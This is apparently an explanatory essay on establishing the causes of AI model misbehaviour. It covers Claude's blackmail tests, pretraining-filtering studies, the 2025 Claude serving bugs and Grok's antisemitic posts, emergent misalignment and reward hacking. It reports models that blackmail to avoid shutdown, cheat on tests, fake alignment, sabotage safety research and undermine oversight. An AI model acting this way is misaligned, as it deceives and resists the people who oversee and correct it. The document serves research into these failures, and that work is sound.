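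The advice chats were the most efficient remedy: 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. A final editing step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, was essential. Without it, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Training on chats in which an AI advises a user on a dilemma was therefore not enough, and most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice.

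### Why a working remedy doesn't prove the cause

All of these experiments added something to Claude's training rather than removing the stories about evil AI, so none directly tested whether those stories had caused the blackmail. Similarly, in the kettle example, checking each recommendation against the shop's stock would stop the chatbot from suggesting the discontinued kettle, but it wouldn't show that the lack of a stock check had put the kettle into its answers.

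In one sense, the lack of good training was clearly a cause, because Claude Opus 4 would probably have blackmailed much less often if Anthropic had trained it on the advice chats. But the same is probably true of the examples with reasons and the documents about the constitution. By this standard, the absence of each remedy is a cause, and an investigator could choose whichever one suited their argument. The experiments show several ways Anthropic could have reduced the behaviour, but they don't show what produced it.

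They also raise a problem for the technical post's explanation, which stresses that the safety training lacked examples of tool use. Training on thousands of examples closely resembling the tests lowered the rate only from 22% to 15%, while the advice chats, which involved no tools or independent action, lowered it to about 1%. Any gap in the training may have had less to do with tools than with how to weigh a goal against other people's interests.

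Kutasov and colleagues tested more directly whether the missing tool use mattered. They took ordinary chat environments used for safety training, added descriptions of tools the model didn't need, and made the system prompts more varied. The model's test scores then improved faster during training, by a small but significant amount. Because the tools and system prompts changed together, the improvement can't be credited to the tools alone.

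Lermen's main criticism is that the experiments offer little support for the message on X. The most effective remedy was training Claude to reason about ethical dilemmas, and stories about admirable AI worked less well. In the discussion below his essay, he gives two other explanations that fit the same results. One is that Claude behaved like a disgruntled employee, drawing on stories about people who blackmail each other and on the clues planted in the emails. The other is that reinforcement learning had given Claude a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many positive stories might have overwhelmed the original cause.

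A commenter defended Anthropic by arguing that why Claude resorted to blackmail and how to fix it are separate questions. A remedy can be stronger than the original cause, so the success of the advice chats isn't evidence against the claim that stories caused the blackmail. The commenter also argued that the experiment with positive stories provides some evidence about the cause, because it shows that what a model reads about AI can affect its behaviour even after normal post-training. That makes harmful stories a plausible source.

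This defence rebuts the claim that Anthropic had no evidence, but it supports only the general idea that stories can influence a model. It doesn't distinguish stories about evil AI, which the message on X named, from stories about desperate employees. Lermen accepts that pretraining on characters affects how models behave, but he objects to treating one particular kind of text as the established source.

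*Rousseau with GPUs* suggests a third alternative, that a model can learn how people use leverage without reading any science fiction, because the internet describes countless wars, betrayals and struggles for power. The essay compares Claude to a prisoner who distrusts the guards because he is a prisoner, not because he saw a film about prisons. On this view, blackmail is an obvious strategy in the situation, and the model may have worked that out for itself, as novelists did.

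Some of Claude's output fits this account. In a transcript that Kutasov and colleagues publish, the model wrote that being shut down would end its ability to pursue its goal of serving American interests, and that using the affair would be the most effective way to prevent the shutdown. It didn't mention a rebellious machine. But a model's output needn't mention the text that shaped its behaviour, so the omission is weak evidence against the influence of stories.

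The scores of later models don't establish whether stories about evil AI caused the blackmail either. Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail completely in this evaluation, but the company trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell near zero, but in situations very different from those scenarios it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have the same training. A remedy can therefore remove a behaviour from the test while leaving much of the underlying problem in place.

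Another difficulty is that later models may have read about the test. *Rousseau with GPUs* points out that they may simply have learned not to use blackmail in this particular story. But most experiments in the technical post used models that Anthropic had pretrained before it published the blackmail study, so those models couldn't have recognised the scenario from it.

### Training models with less text about AI

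The most direct way to find out whether text about AI makes models behave badly is to pretrain one model with that text and another without it. This would be extremely expensive with a model the size of Claude. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports this experiment on much smaller models. It appeared in January, four months before Anthropic's explanations.

The study compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from web text in which passages about AI had been replaced with other material. The remaining two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. One model's documents described AI systems behaving badly, and the other's described them behaving well. Training each model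 took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip.

The researchers then asked the models what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one good and one bad option. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The researchers had based some scenarios on articles about AI safety and written the artificial documents to match them. They based others on textbooks and wrote no matching documents for these, to test whether the effects would carry over.

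| Pretraining data | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced bad choices by 14 percentage points on the article questions and 18 points on the textbook questions. It removed the suspected cause instead of adding a remedy, which is the comparison missing from Anthropic's account. For small models, this comparison tests whether training on text about AI makes bad choices more likely.

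The results also show that how well a remedy works is a poor guide to the cause. Adding good examples cut bad choices on the article questions from 45% to 9%, although all the ordinary text about AI was still there. That fall doesn't show that negative stories caused nearly all the bad choices. A model trained on very little text about AI still made a bad choice 31% of the time, so much of the behaviour must have had another source.

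Adding documents about badly behaved AI had a smaller effect, raising the rate by 6 points on the article questions and not at all on the held-out ones. This doesn't fit well with the idea that each additional story about evil AI makes a model worse. But ordinary text already contained many such stories, so their influence may have reached its limit before the researchers added more.

The higher figures are harder to interpret because a model that guessed would choose the bad option half the time. Each question had two options, and the researchers presented them in both orders. The model trained on extra bad examples chose the bad option 51% of the time, so it had no clear preference. This is very different from a 96% blackmail rate, because the model wasn't consistently choosing to deceive people or seize power.

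### Whether the effects survive post-training

Claude had been through extensive post-training before the blackmail tests, so effects seen in a base model might not have survived that training. Tice and colleagues put all four models through the same post-training, first fine-tuning them on about 2 million conversations, including safety examples, and then training them on pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, when instructed by a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training included text about well-behaved AI made a bad choice on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

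After post-training, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour made fewer bad choices than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to more bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training. But when they added such documents only near the end of pretraining, the harmful effect lasted through post-training. The influence of evil-AI stories therefore depends on when they appear in training and what training follows.

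This complicates the message on X. Anthropic's explanation depends on the stories leaving a tendency that post-training doesn't remove. Experiments on the small models show that pretraining can have a lasting effect, but also that extra bad examples don't always make the finished model worse. The small models also weren't trained with the kind of reinforcement learning large developers use, which could strengthen or weaken the effects of pretraining.

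### From small models to Claude

The filter covered general discussion of AI as well as hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, much of which could have been neutral or even favourable to AI. The 14-point improvement therefore can't be attributed specifically to the removal of evil-AI stories. To measure their effect, researchers would have to train one model with only the hostile portrayals removed and another with the same amount of neutral writing about AI removed, then compare the two.

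Tice and colleagues also point out that their questions were much simpler than a real task. Their models couldn't read a series of emails, discover the affair and use it in a threat. A model may choose the worse of two written options but be unlikely to carry out such a plan, or choose the better one and still blackmail someone when it has to come up with its own plan.

Because of the cost, the researchers trained each version only once. Their error bars show how much the results varied with prompt wording, not how much they would vary across repeated training runs. The improvement from filtering appeared on both sets of questions, which makes a fluke less likely, but both sets tested the same two models.

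A study co-author commented below Lermen's essay that removing nearly all discussion of AI had brought a "modest improvement", and that adding positive documents had worked so much better that the team didn't make filtering a main recommendation. The co-author thinks negative writing about AI does have an effect but is unsure whether it is the most important risk.

Later experiments at Anthropic support part of the study. Like Tice and colleagues, Kutasov's team found that training on documents about well-behaved AI improved a model's conduct and that the benefit lasted through further training. They used larger models and more realistic tests, so this is useful evidence for the remedy. But they didn't repeat the comparison with filtered data, which matters more for the claim about the cause. Tice and colleagues have released their models, data and questions, so other researchers can check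 the filtering result or try a narrower filter.

The evidence makes it plausible that writing about AI contributed to Claude's behaviour, but this is an inference from a comparison that used much smaller models and a different kind of test. The more specific claim that stories about *evil* AI were the original source has less support. Neither team removed only those stories or compared them with stories about people who blackmail each other.

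Anthropic could test the competing explanations without pretraining a new Claude, because it already knows how to add stories to a base model and measure the change in blackmail. It could give one copy of the model stories about AI systems that resist shutdown, another copy stories about employees who blackmail their managers, and a third copy stories without threats. If only the AI stories increased blackmail, Anthropic's explanation would become more credible. If the employee stories increased it just as much, the company would have to explain why it had singled out evil AI. The experiment would test whether stories about AI have a different effect from other stories about blackmail, which Anthropic assumed in its message on X. It couldn't show how much the stories in Claude's original training data had contributed, because it would only measure the effect of adding more text.

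## Claude and Grok in 2025, when the reported cause lay outside training

Two failures in the summer of 2025 looked to outsiders like results of training. In July, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler on the social network X, and in August and September Claude's answers got worse. xAI blamed the instructions Grok had received, and Anthropic blamed the software that serves Claude. If Anthropic is right, training had nothing to do with the decline in Claude's answers, but training could still be part of the cause of Grok's posts even if xAI is right about the instructions.

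### Three faults in the software that serves Claude

Users began complaining about Claude in early August, and Anthropic had opened an investigation by the end of the month. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three separate bugs.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests went to servers set up for very long ones | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
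| Unsuitable tokens received high probabilities | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Not published |
| The most probable token sometimes dropped out | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | Not published |

The first fault was in routing. Anthropic was preparing some servers to handle inputs of up to a million tokens, and a few ordinary requests went to them by mistake and got worse answers. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests across its servers sent many more to those servers. Follow-up messages tended to return to the same server, so one person could get a run of bad answers while another noticed nothing.

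About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. Misrouting a small share of requests can affect many people. Even at the initial rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 unrelated requests would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A shortcut meant to speed up the software occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely belonged in the text. The answer to a question in English might include a Thai word, and code might contain an obvious syntax error.

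The third fault affected how the software picks each token, which it does at random from a shortlist of the most probable ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to make the shortlist. A bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made the result completely wrong. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 95% as the capital of France, "Lyon" 3% and everything else 2%. If the bug drops "Paris" from the shortlist, the software picks "Lyon" 60% of the time. A user would think the model had forgotten the capital, although the weights had produced the right probabilities.

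Anthropic had come close to finding this bug in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a precision mismatch. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the highest-ranked token could differ between steps. In August 2025 they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. The mismatch was real, but the faulty shortlist could also make the most probable token disappear, and the workaround had been hiding that bug.

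The case illustrates the danger Card saw in fixing only the last cause in a single chain of whys. The workaround acted close to the harm, so it protected users before anyone had found the cause.

### Why the faults were hard to find

From 25 August, a Sonnet 4 user could encounter the first two faults and possibly the third. Outside commentators also stressed the difficulty of running Claude on three kinds of hardware, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random deterioration. When complaints spiked on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's routine change in routing.

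The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. The third bug was especially hard to find because whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

Engineers tested that bug's link to the TPU software with a short piece of code that reproduced the faulty shortlist but gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, the link is inferred from user reports that were compatible with the bug. Engineers tried hard to reproduce it on Sonnet 4 and couldn't, but they removed the new code there too as a precaution.

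Anthropic had sounded surer about Sonnet 4 a week earlier. In a status notice of 9 September, part of *Model output quality* (2025), it stated that a bug had affected both Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, and the dates suggest that it meant this one. Failing to reproduce an intermittent bug doesn't rule it out as a cause, but Anthropic was right to state the link more cautiously in the postmortem.

### A chain that begins with a changed model

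Anthropic says that infrastructure bugs alone caused the problems with Claude, and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. If so, a user who asked in late August why Claude was getting worse and answered "because Anthropic changed the model" would have started with a false answer. The next answer, perhaps that the company wanted to save money or had retrained Claude carelessly, might have sounded reasonable, but it and every later answer would have explained something that didn't happen. Restoring an older set of weights would not have helped either, because it doesn't stop requests from going to the wrong server.

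The pattern of complaints gave some reason to suspect a cause other than new weights. New weights would normally affect everyone using the model, but some people saw serious problems while others saw none. Several Claude models also had trouble at about the same time. Sonnet 4 users on Amazon's cloud service were much less exposed to the routing fault, which affected at most 0.18% of requests there.

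An outsider could have compared Sonnet 4's answers to the same prompts through Anthropic and through Amazon. In the worst hour, 20 separate conversations through Anthropic would have had a 97% chance of including a misrouted one. At the August rate of 0.8%, the chance would have been only 15%. The tester would still have had to distinguish a bad answer caused by misrouting from one of Claude's ordinary mistakes.

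In the routing case, Anthropic doesn't explain why servers prepared for long inputs answered short requests badly, or say whether they ran exactly the same weights as the other servers. If they ran a version with different training, training would be part of the explanation.

### xAI's explanation for Grok's posts

Grok replies to posts on X when a user tags it. On 4 July 2025, Elon Musk, who owns xAI, announced that the company had improved Grok "significantly". On 8 July, Grok named Hitler as the best person to deal with an X user, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about surnames. *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm* (2025), from Josh Gottheimer's office, contains a letter from members of Congress that quotes many of the posts.

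Several outsiders suspected the model or its training. According to Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought xAI had probably begun using its next model, Grok 4, and that a fix would probably require retraining. The American Prospect (2025) argued that training a model to be "anti-woke" brings out every antisocial association in the language, including Nazism. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, Solomon Messing of New York University said a shift in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt, but that it was hard to be sure.

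Grok's own explanation was that "Elon's recent tweaks" had "dialed down the woke filters". The members of Congress based their first question to Musk on this remark, but Grok may have drawn it from X posts about Musk's announcement.

xAI's account changed over the week. Its first statement mentioned updating the model "where training could be improved". Musk then said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and later blamed "a system prompt regression", as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler* reports. On 12 July the company posted a fuller explanation, which the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code outside the model had added a set of old instructions to the bot's prompt. They stayed there for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off.

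xAI said it had found the harmful instructions through "multiple ablations and experiments". In an ablation, researchers remove one part of a system and see what changes. The company blamed three lines. The first said that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of a post, and the last told it to reply like a human and be engaging. Together, xAI said, they led the bot to put engagement ahead of its values and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

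### What outsiders could check

Removing a line from the instructions and checking whether the posts stop is the right kind of test, because it could have shown that the instructions weren't the cause. If xAI did what it describes, it tested whether the instructions caused the posts. But it published its conclusion without the results, so outsiders can't judge the experiment. It doesn't say how many threads it replayed, how often Grok produced hateful replies with all the instructions in place, or how much that rate fell when it removed each line.

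They had one partial check, the Grok system prompts that xAI had begun publishing in May after blaming an "unauthorized modification" for the bot's sudden, repeated references to "white genocide" in South Africa. Willison found that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published prompts. This is compatible with xAI's account, in which separate code added the line, but it also means that the public record didn't show everything the bot was given.

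Over the holiday weekend before the posts, xAI had told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025). Many users blamed this instruction for the posts, and xAI later deleted it. It isn't among the three lines the company named, and Grok 4's prompt still allowed politically incorrect statements, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views*. xAI doesn't report what happened when it removed that line alone, or whether the old instructions would have done the same damage without it.

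Part of xAI's explanation also fits some of the posts poorly. An instruction to match the tone of a thread explains why Grok echoed extremists, but Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. The line about giving offence might explain those references, or they might have had another cause.

Grok behaved better after it returned, but by then xAI had deleted the instructions, rewritten the surrounding system, taken steps to block hate speech before Grok could post it and released Grok 4. Any of these could have reduced the hateful posts, so the improvement doesn't show whether the instructions caused them. The quick return counts against Ringer's prediction that a fix would need retraining, though a filter can hide a fault in the weights without repairing it.

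### A trigger and a disposition

None of the three instructions mentioned Hitler or Jews, and a model could follow them all by being blunt, informal and funny without praising Hitler. The instructions may explain why the posts appeared on 8 July and not on 6 July, but they don't explain why this model responded to them as it did, which depended on its weights and therefore on its training.

Members of Congress asked why an observer shouldn't conclude that the posts reflected patterns in Grok's training data and weights. xAI's head of legal affairs, Lily Lim, replied in an August letter obtained by Jewish Insider that "no alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning" were involved and that the fault was isolated to the bot's connection with X.

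Lim's reply bears only on what triggered the posts. If xAI had not altered the weights, then a change in training didn't set off the posts, and Messing and Ringer were wrong about the trigger. But earlier training could still have contributed, because a cause doesn't have to be new. Messing made a related point when he compared relying on one system prompt to hold back Nazi rhetoric to attaching an aeroplane's wings with duct tape. He would have dealt with such behaviour in post-training, or had a second model screen the replies.

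Little is known about what in Grok's training could have contributed to the posts. xAI told the people who rated Grok's answers to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", according to a Business Insider investigation described by CBS News. No published experiment connects this guidance to the posts, so a causal chain that includes it relies on a plausible but assumed link.

A third branch concerns how xAI manages its code. The company says it tests the bot and its prompt before each release, but it doesn't explain why abandoned instructions were still in the system or how the update got past those tests. It noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July but didn't turn the bot off until 3:13 that afternoon. The incident was also the second in about two months that xAI had blamed on a change to the bot's instructions. Studying the two incidents together, as Peerally and colleagues recommend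 for hospitals, would draw attention to who can change those instructions and who checks them.

### The same weights in a different set-up

An investigator can test whether a behaviour comes from something outside the weights by keeping the weights fixed and asking the model the same questions with different instructions, on different servers or with a different method of picking tokens. If the behaviour disappears, the change in set-up stopped it. If it persists, the next places to look are the weights and anything both set-ups share.

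The Grok analysis also needs the reverse comparison, which keeps the instructions fixed and changes the weights. The figures below are invented and show how many of 1,000 replies praise Hitler.

| | Usual instructions | Old instructions added |
|---|---|---|
| Grok's weights | 0 | 50 |
| Another model's weights | 0 | 2 |

Removing the instructions prevents all 50 hateful replies (first row), and changing the model prevents 48 of them (last column). The instructions and the model are both causes, and it makes no sense to divide the blame into percentages, since either change alone would prevent nearly all the harm. An investigator would call this an instruction problem after seeing only the first row, or a training problem after seeing only the last column.

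xAI claimed a real result for the first row when it said that no other service using a Grok model was affected. This would be good evidence if those services ran the same weights and faced similar material. But the bot on X was reading threads full of provocations, while someone using Grok to write a spreadsheet formula was not. A fairer test would give the model the same threads with and without the old instructions. xAI says it replayed threads after the repair, though again without publishing the results. Because the company released the text of the instructions, outsiders could add them to other developers' models and fill in the second row, at least roughly.

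The New York Times ran a comparison close to the first row. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its API, using system prompts that xAI had published at different dates. FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes an account in which xAI's updates had, by 11 July, moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third. If the weights stayed the same, changing the system prompt could shift Grok's political answers without retraining, though not always in the direction Musk wanted. But the test measured political slant, and it couldn't include the lines xAI blamed for the Hitler posts, because those lines were never in the published prompts.

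Outsiders see only a model's name, so they must usually trust that the weights are the same. They also need many runs, because two answers can differ by chance. A replay could also have missed Anthropic's third bug, because a test server with little traffic and debugging tools switched on might have produced perfect answers while the same system was giving users faulty ones.

"MechaHitler" reappeared within days of the repair, for a different reason. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet and found the meme about its predecessor's posts. Willison quotes xAI's explanation and the instruction the company added, telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Someone who saw only the answer might have concluded that Grok 4 had learned to think of itself as Hitler. Asking the same question with search switched off would have tested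 that.

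## Experiments in which the same training examples taught different things

Even when a behaviour comes from training, finding the examples behind it may not explain it. Suppose a model gives malicious advice and an investigator finds thousands of pieces of insecure code in its fine-tuning data. Researchers have also trained models on the same kind of code without making them malicious, so "it was in the data" would be accurate but wouldn't explain why this model became malicious.

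### Insecure code, with and without a reason

In the best-known experiment of this kind, run in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad misconduct that appears after training on a narrow task. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, describes the result and reproduces it.

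How often it happened depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

The controls are more informative than either rate. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise when Betley's team trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The first control rules out programming examples as the cause. The second shows that the flaws alone weren't enough, because the code was of the same insecure kind. An investigator who searched for insecure code would find it in the training data of both the malicious model and the educational control.

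Wang and colleagues found the same pattern outside programming. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to help write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on the wrong answers made the model broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. For example, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

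The effect of bad examples also depended on the data around them. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but in code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were bad. So a bad example that is harmless in one dataset can contribute to misconduct in another.

The format of training examples also affected what models learned. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of training examples without changing their content. For instance, they turned bad medical advice about donating blood into a short computer program that applied the same bad rule. Changing the format cut misalignment by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets they tested.

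### Rewarded cheating, with and without permission

Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025) examined a similar question about reinforcement learning. The researchers trained models on programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating, so the reward signal favoured cheating, a problem known as reward hacking. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and faked agreement with their developers' aims.

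MacDiarmid and colleagues then repeated the training with a system prompt that described the cheating as acceptable. The models still learned to cheat, but the cheating no longer led to wider misconduct. This technique, called inoculation prompting, was the most reliable remedy the team tried.

Jose and Stastny, working with the safety organisation Redwood Research, reproduced both results on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the model on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, five times under each of three conditions. The model could cheat without permission in the first condition and with permission in the second, and the researchers closed the loopholes in the third. They averaged ten measures of misconduct, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system. Models that cheated without permission scored between 0.25 and 0.36,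 where higher is worse. Models that cheated with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

Training rewarded cheating whether or not the model had permission to cheat. This explains why all the models cheated, but not why only some became broadly misaligned. To explain the wider misconduct, an investigator also needs to know the wording of the training prompt.

Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same examples. Jose and Stastny tried to give permission to cheat in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as compatible with good conduct. The model's answers then favoured cheating, even when an opponent argued against it. But after learning to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. Its answers about cheating did not reliably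 predict what it would learn from being rewarded for it.

In another experiment, about 19,000 documents associated cheating with judging actions by their consequences. Training on the documents alone or rewarding cheating alone had little effect on the model's ethical answers. Doing both made the model much more likely to reason from consequences. Grok's behavior similarly depended on both its instructions and its weights.

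Other teams have had less consistent results. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues (2026), who also tried to replicate Anthropic's study, found no measurable benefit from giving the model permission to cheat. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks. It scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but deceived people and undermined oversight more often in other tests, so whether cheating appears to spread depends partly on which misconduct researchers test for.

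Giving permission may also hide misconduct rather than prevent it. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which studied supervised fine-tuning, suggests that the model may learn to show a trait only when it sees a certain cue. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) cites evidence that harmless prompts resembling the training instruction can bring the misconduct back after standard tests have found none. The educational requests in Betley's control could have worked the same way. Asking that model the unrelated questions in a classroom setting would help show whether it had learned no malice or had learned to act maliciously only in lessons.

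### What the models might have learned

OpenAI's researchers attribute emergent misalignment to the characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining, some of which are villains. On their account, fine-tuning on bad advice makes the model more likely to imitate villains, because they are likely to give such advice. The model then shows their other habits too.

To look for these characters, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning and narrowed 2.1 million of them to the ten that most strongly affected misalignment. The strongest, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, was usually active when the model read speech by morally dubious characters. They tested the feature's link to misalignment by changing the models' internal activity.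 Adding the feature made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed the misaligned models' bad behaviour.

The feature's origin is harder to establish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracted a persona pattern from a model before any harmful fine-tuning, which supports part of the account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the source of such features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits Anthropic's suspicion that fiction contributed to Claude's blackmail. But a model trained without those stories might have formed the same features from other text, so the link remains an inference.

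Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how closely 822 test prompts resembled the harmful training data. The closer the resemblance, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance from the training data and malice was −0.73. Prompting a model to act out an evil persona produced no such pattern.

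That is good evidence that fine-tuning and prompting work differently, but fine-tuning could still strengthen a persona mainly on prompts that resemble its training data. Li and colleagues found a more serious problem for the persona account. In one open model, the internal changes associated with bad medical advice were almost unrelated to those associated with insecure code, so a single villainous persona is unlikely to explain every case.

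Another explanation is that narrow fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that began with better behaviour deteriorated more, which fits this view. But Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on wrong answers made a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training roughly as misaligned as the ordinary version, so loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation there. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) considers a different kind of damage, in which the model becomes worse at keeping its characters distinct. It proposes preserving that ability during harmful fine-tuning and checking whether the model still becomes malicious.

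### Replications in 2026

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced Betley's result on GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently. Both had more than 200 billion parameters. They trained each model on insecure code and on secure code, and repeated both runs with a different random seed (the number that sets the chance elements of training). Three more models showed the effect with one seed and not the other. An investigator who trained any of those three only once could have found the effect or missed it, depending on the seed.

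However, the effect doesn't strictly require a large model. Wang and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues' finding that models with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Li and colleagues also found the effect in models of 14 to 32 billion parameters, mostly after training on bad advice. Insecure code may be a weak trigger for smaller models.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed enough to repair the model, which then resisted the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared and they could make the model misaligned again. Much of what the model seemed to learn about good conduct came from the difference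 in length.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested 8 open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. It also points out that these rates, as usually measured, depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge (usually another language model) and the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. Two teams could therefore disagree about whether training caused misconduct because they measured it differently.

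### Retraining with one ingredient changed

These experiments suggest several ways to test a claim about training. They answer different questions, and a result from one can't always replace another.

| Test | What it can establish | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain with one ingredient changed | Whether the ingredient affected this kind of model | Extra training runs |
| Compare checkpoints | When the behaviour appeared | Copies saved during training |
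| Score matched outputs | Whether the reward favours a feature of the answer | Access to the reward signal |
| Data attribution | Which examples probably influenced an output | The weights, the training data and a check by retraining |

Retraining comes closest to answering the "why?" directly, because it creates the model that would have existed without the suspected cause. A careful version has five steps:

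1. State the claim as a comparison, such as "the model is more malicious than it would be if the same code were secure".
2. Start two groups of models from the same weights and change only the suspected ingredient, keeping the amount, length and format of the data the same.
3. Train several models in each group with different random seeds.
4. Give all the models the same tests, including questions unlike the training data.
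5. Check whether the gap between the groups is larger than the variation within them.

Rao and colleagues' first comparison failed at the second step because the safe answers differed from the risky ones in length as well as safety. Schreiber and Goldstein's two seeds show why the third step matters.

Testing a claim about fine-tuning often takes little compute. Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model on 5,400 examples in 43 updates to its weights. Testing a claim about pretraining usually means using small models, as Tice and colleagues did, and these might not show a behaviour that appears mainly in larger ones.

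Even a carefully controlled removal can be hard to interpret. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed sentences that supported particular facts from the training data of small language models. The models' accuracy on those facts was already low, at about 20%, and fell by less than 4 percentage points. The models still got some of the facts right, perhaps because they could learn or guess them from related text. If a behaviour persists after the suspected examples are removed, those examples weren't necessary for it, but they may still have contributed to it in the original model.

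Removing examples can also affect other behaviour. Deleting sentences about Warsaw made the model less likely to name Warsaw as the capital of other countries. It could then correctly choose Prague for the Czech Republic, a question it had previously got wrong, even though nobody had added information about Prague. An investigator who saw only the improved answer might credit the wrong part of the data.

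### Comparing checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. An investigator can run the same test on a series of checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared and rule out later events as its cause. OpenAI used this kind of evidence when it observed mentions of goblins rising during training.

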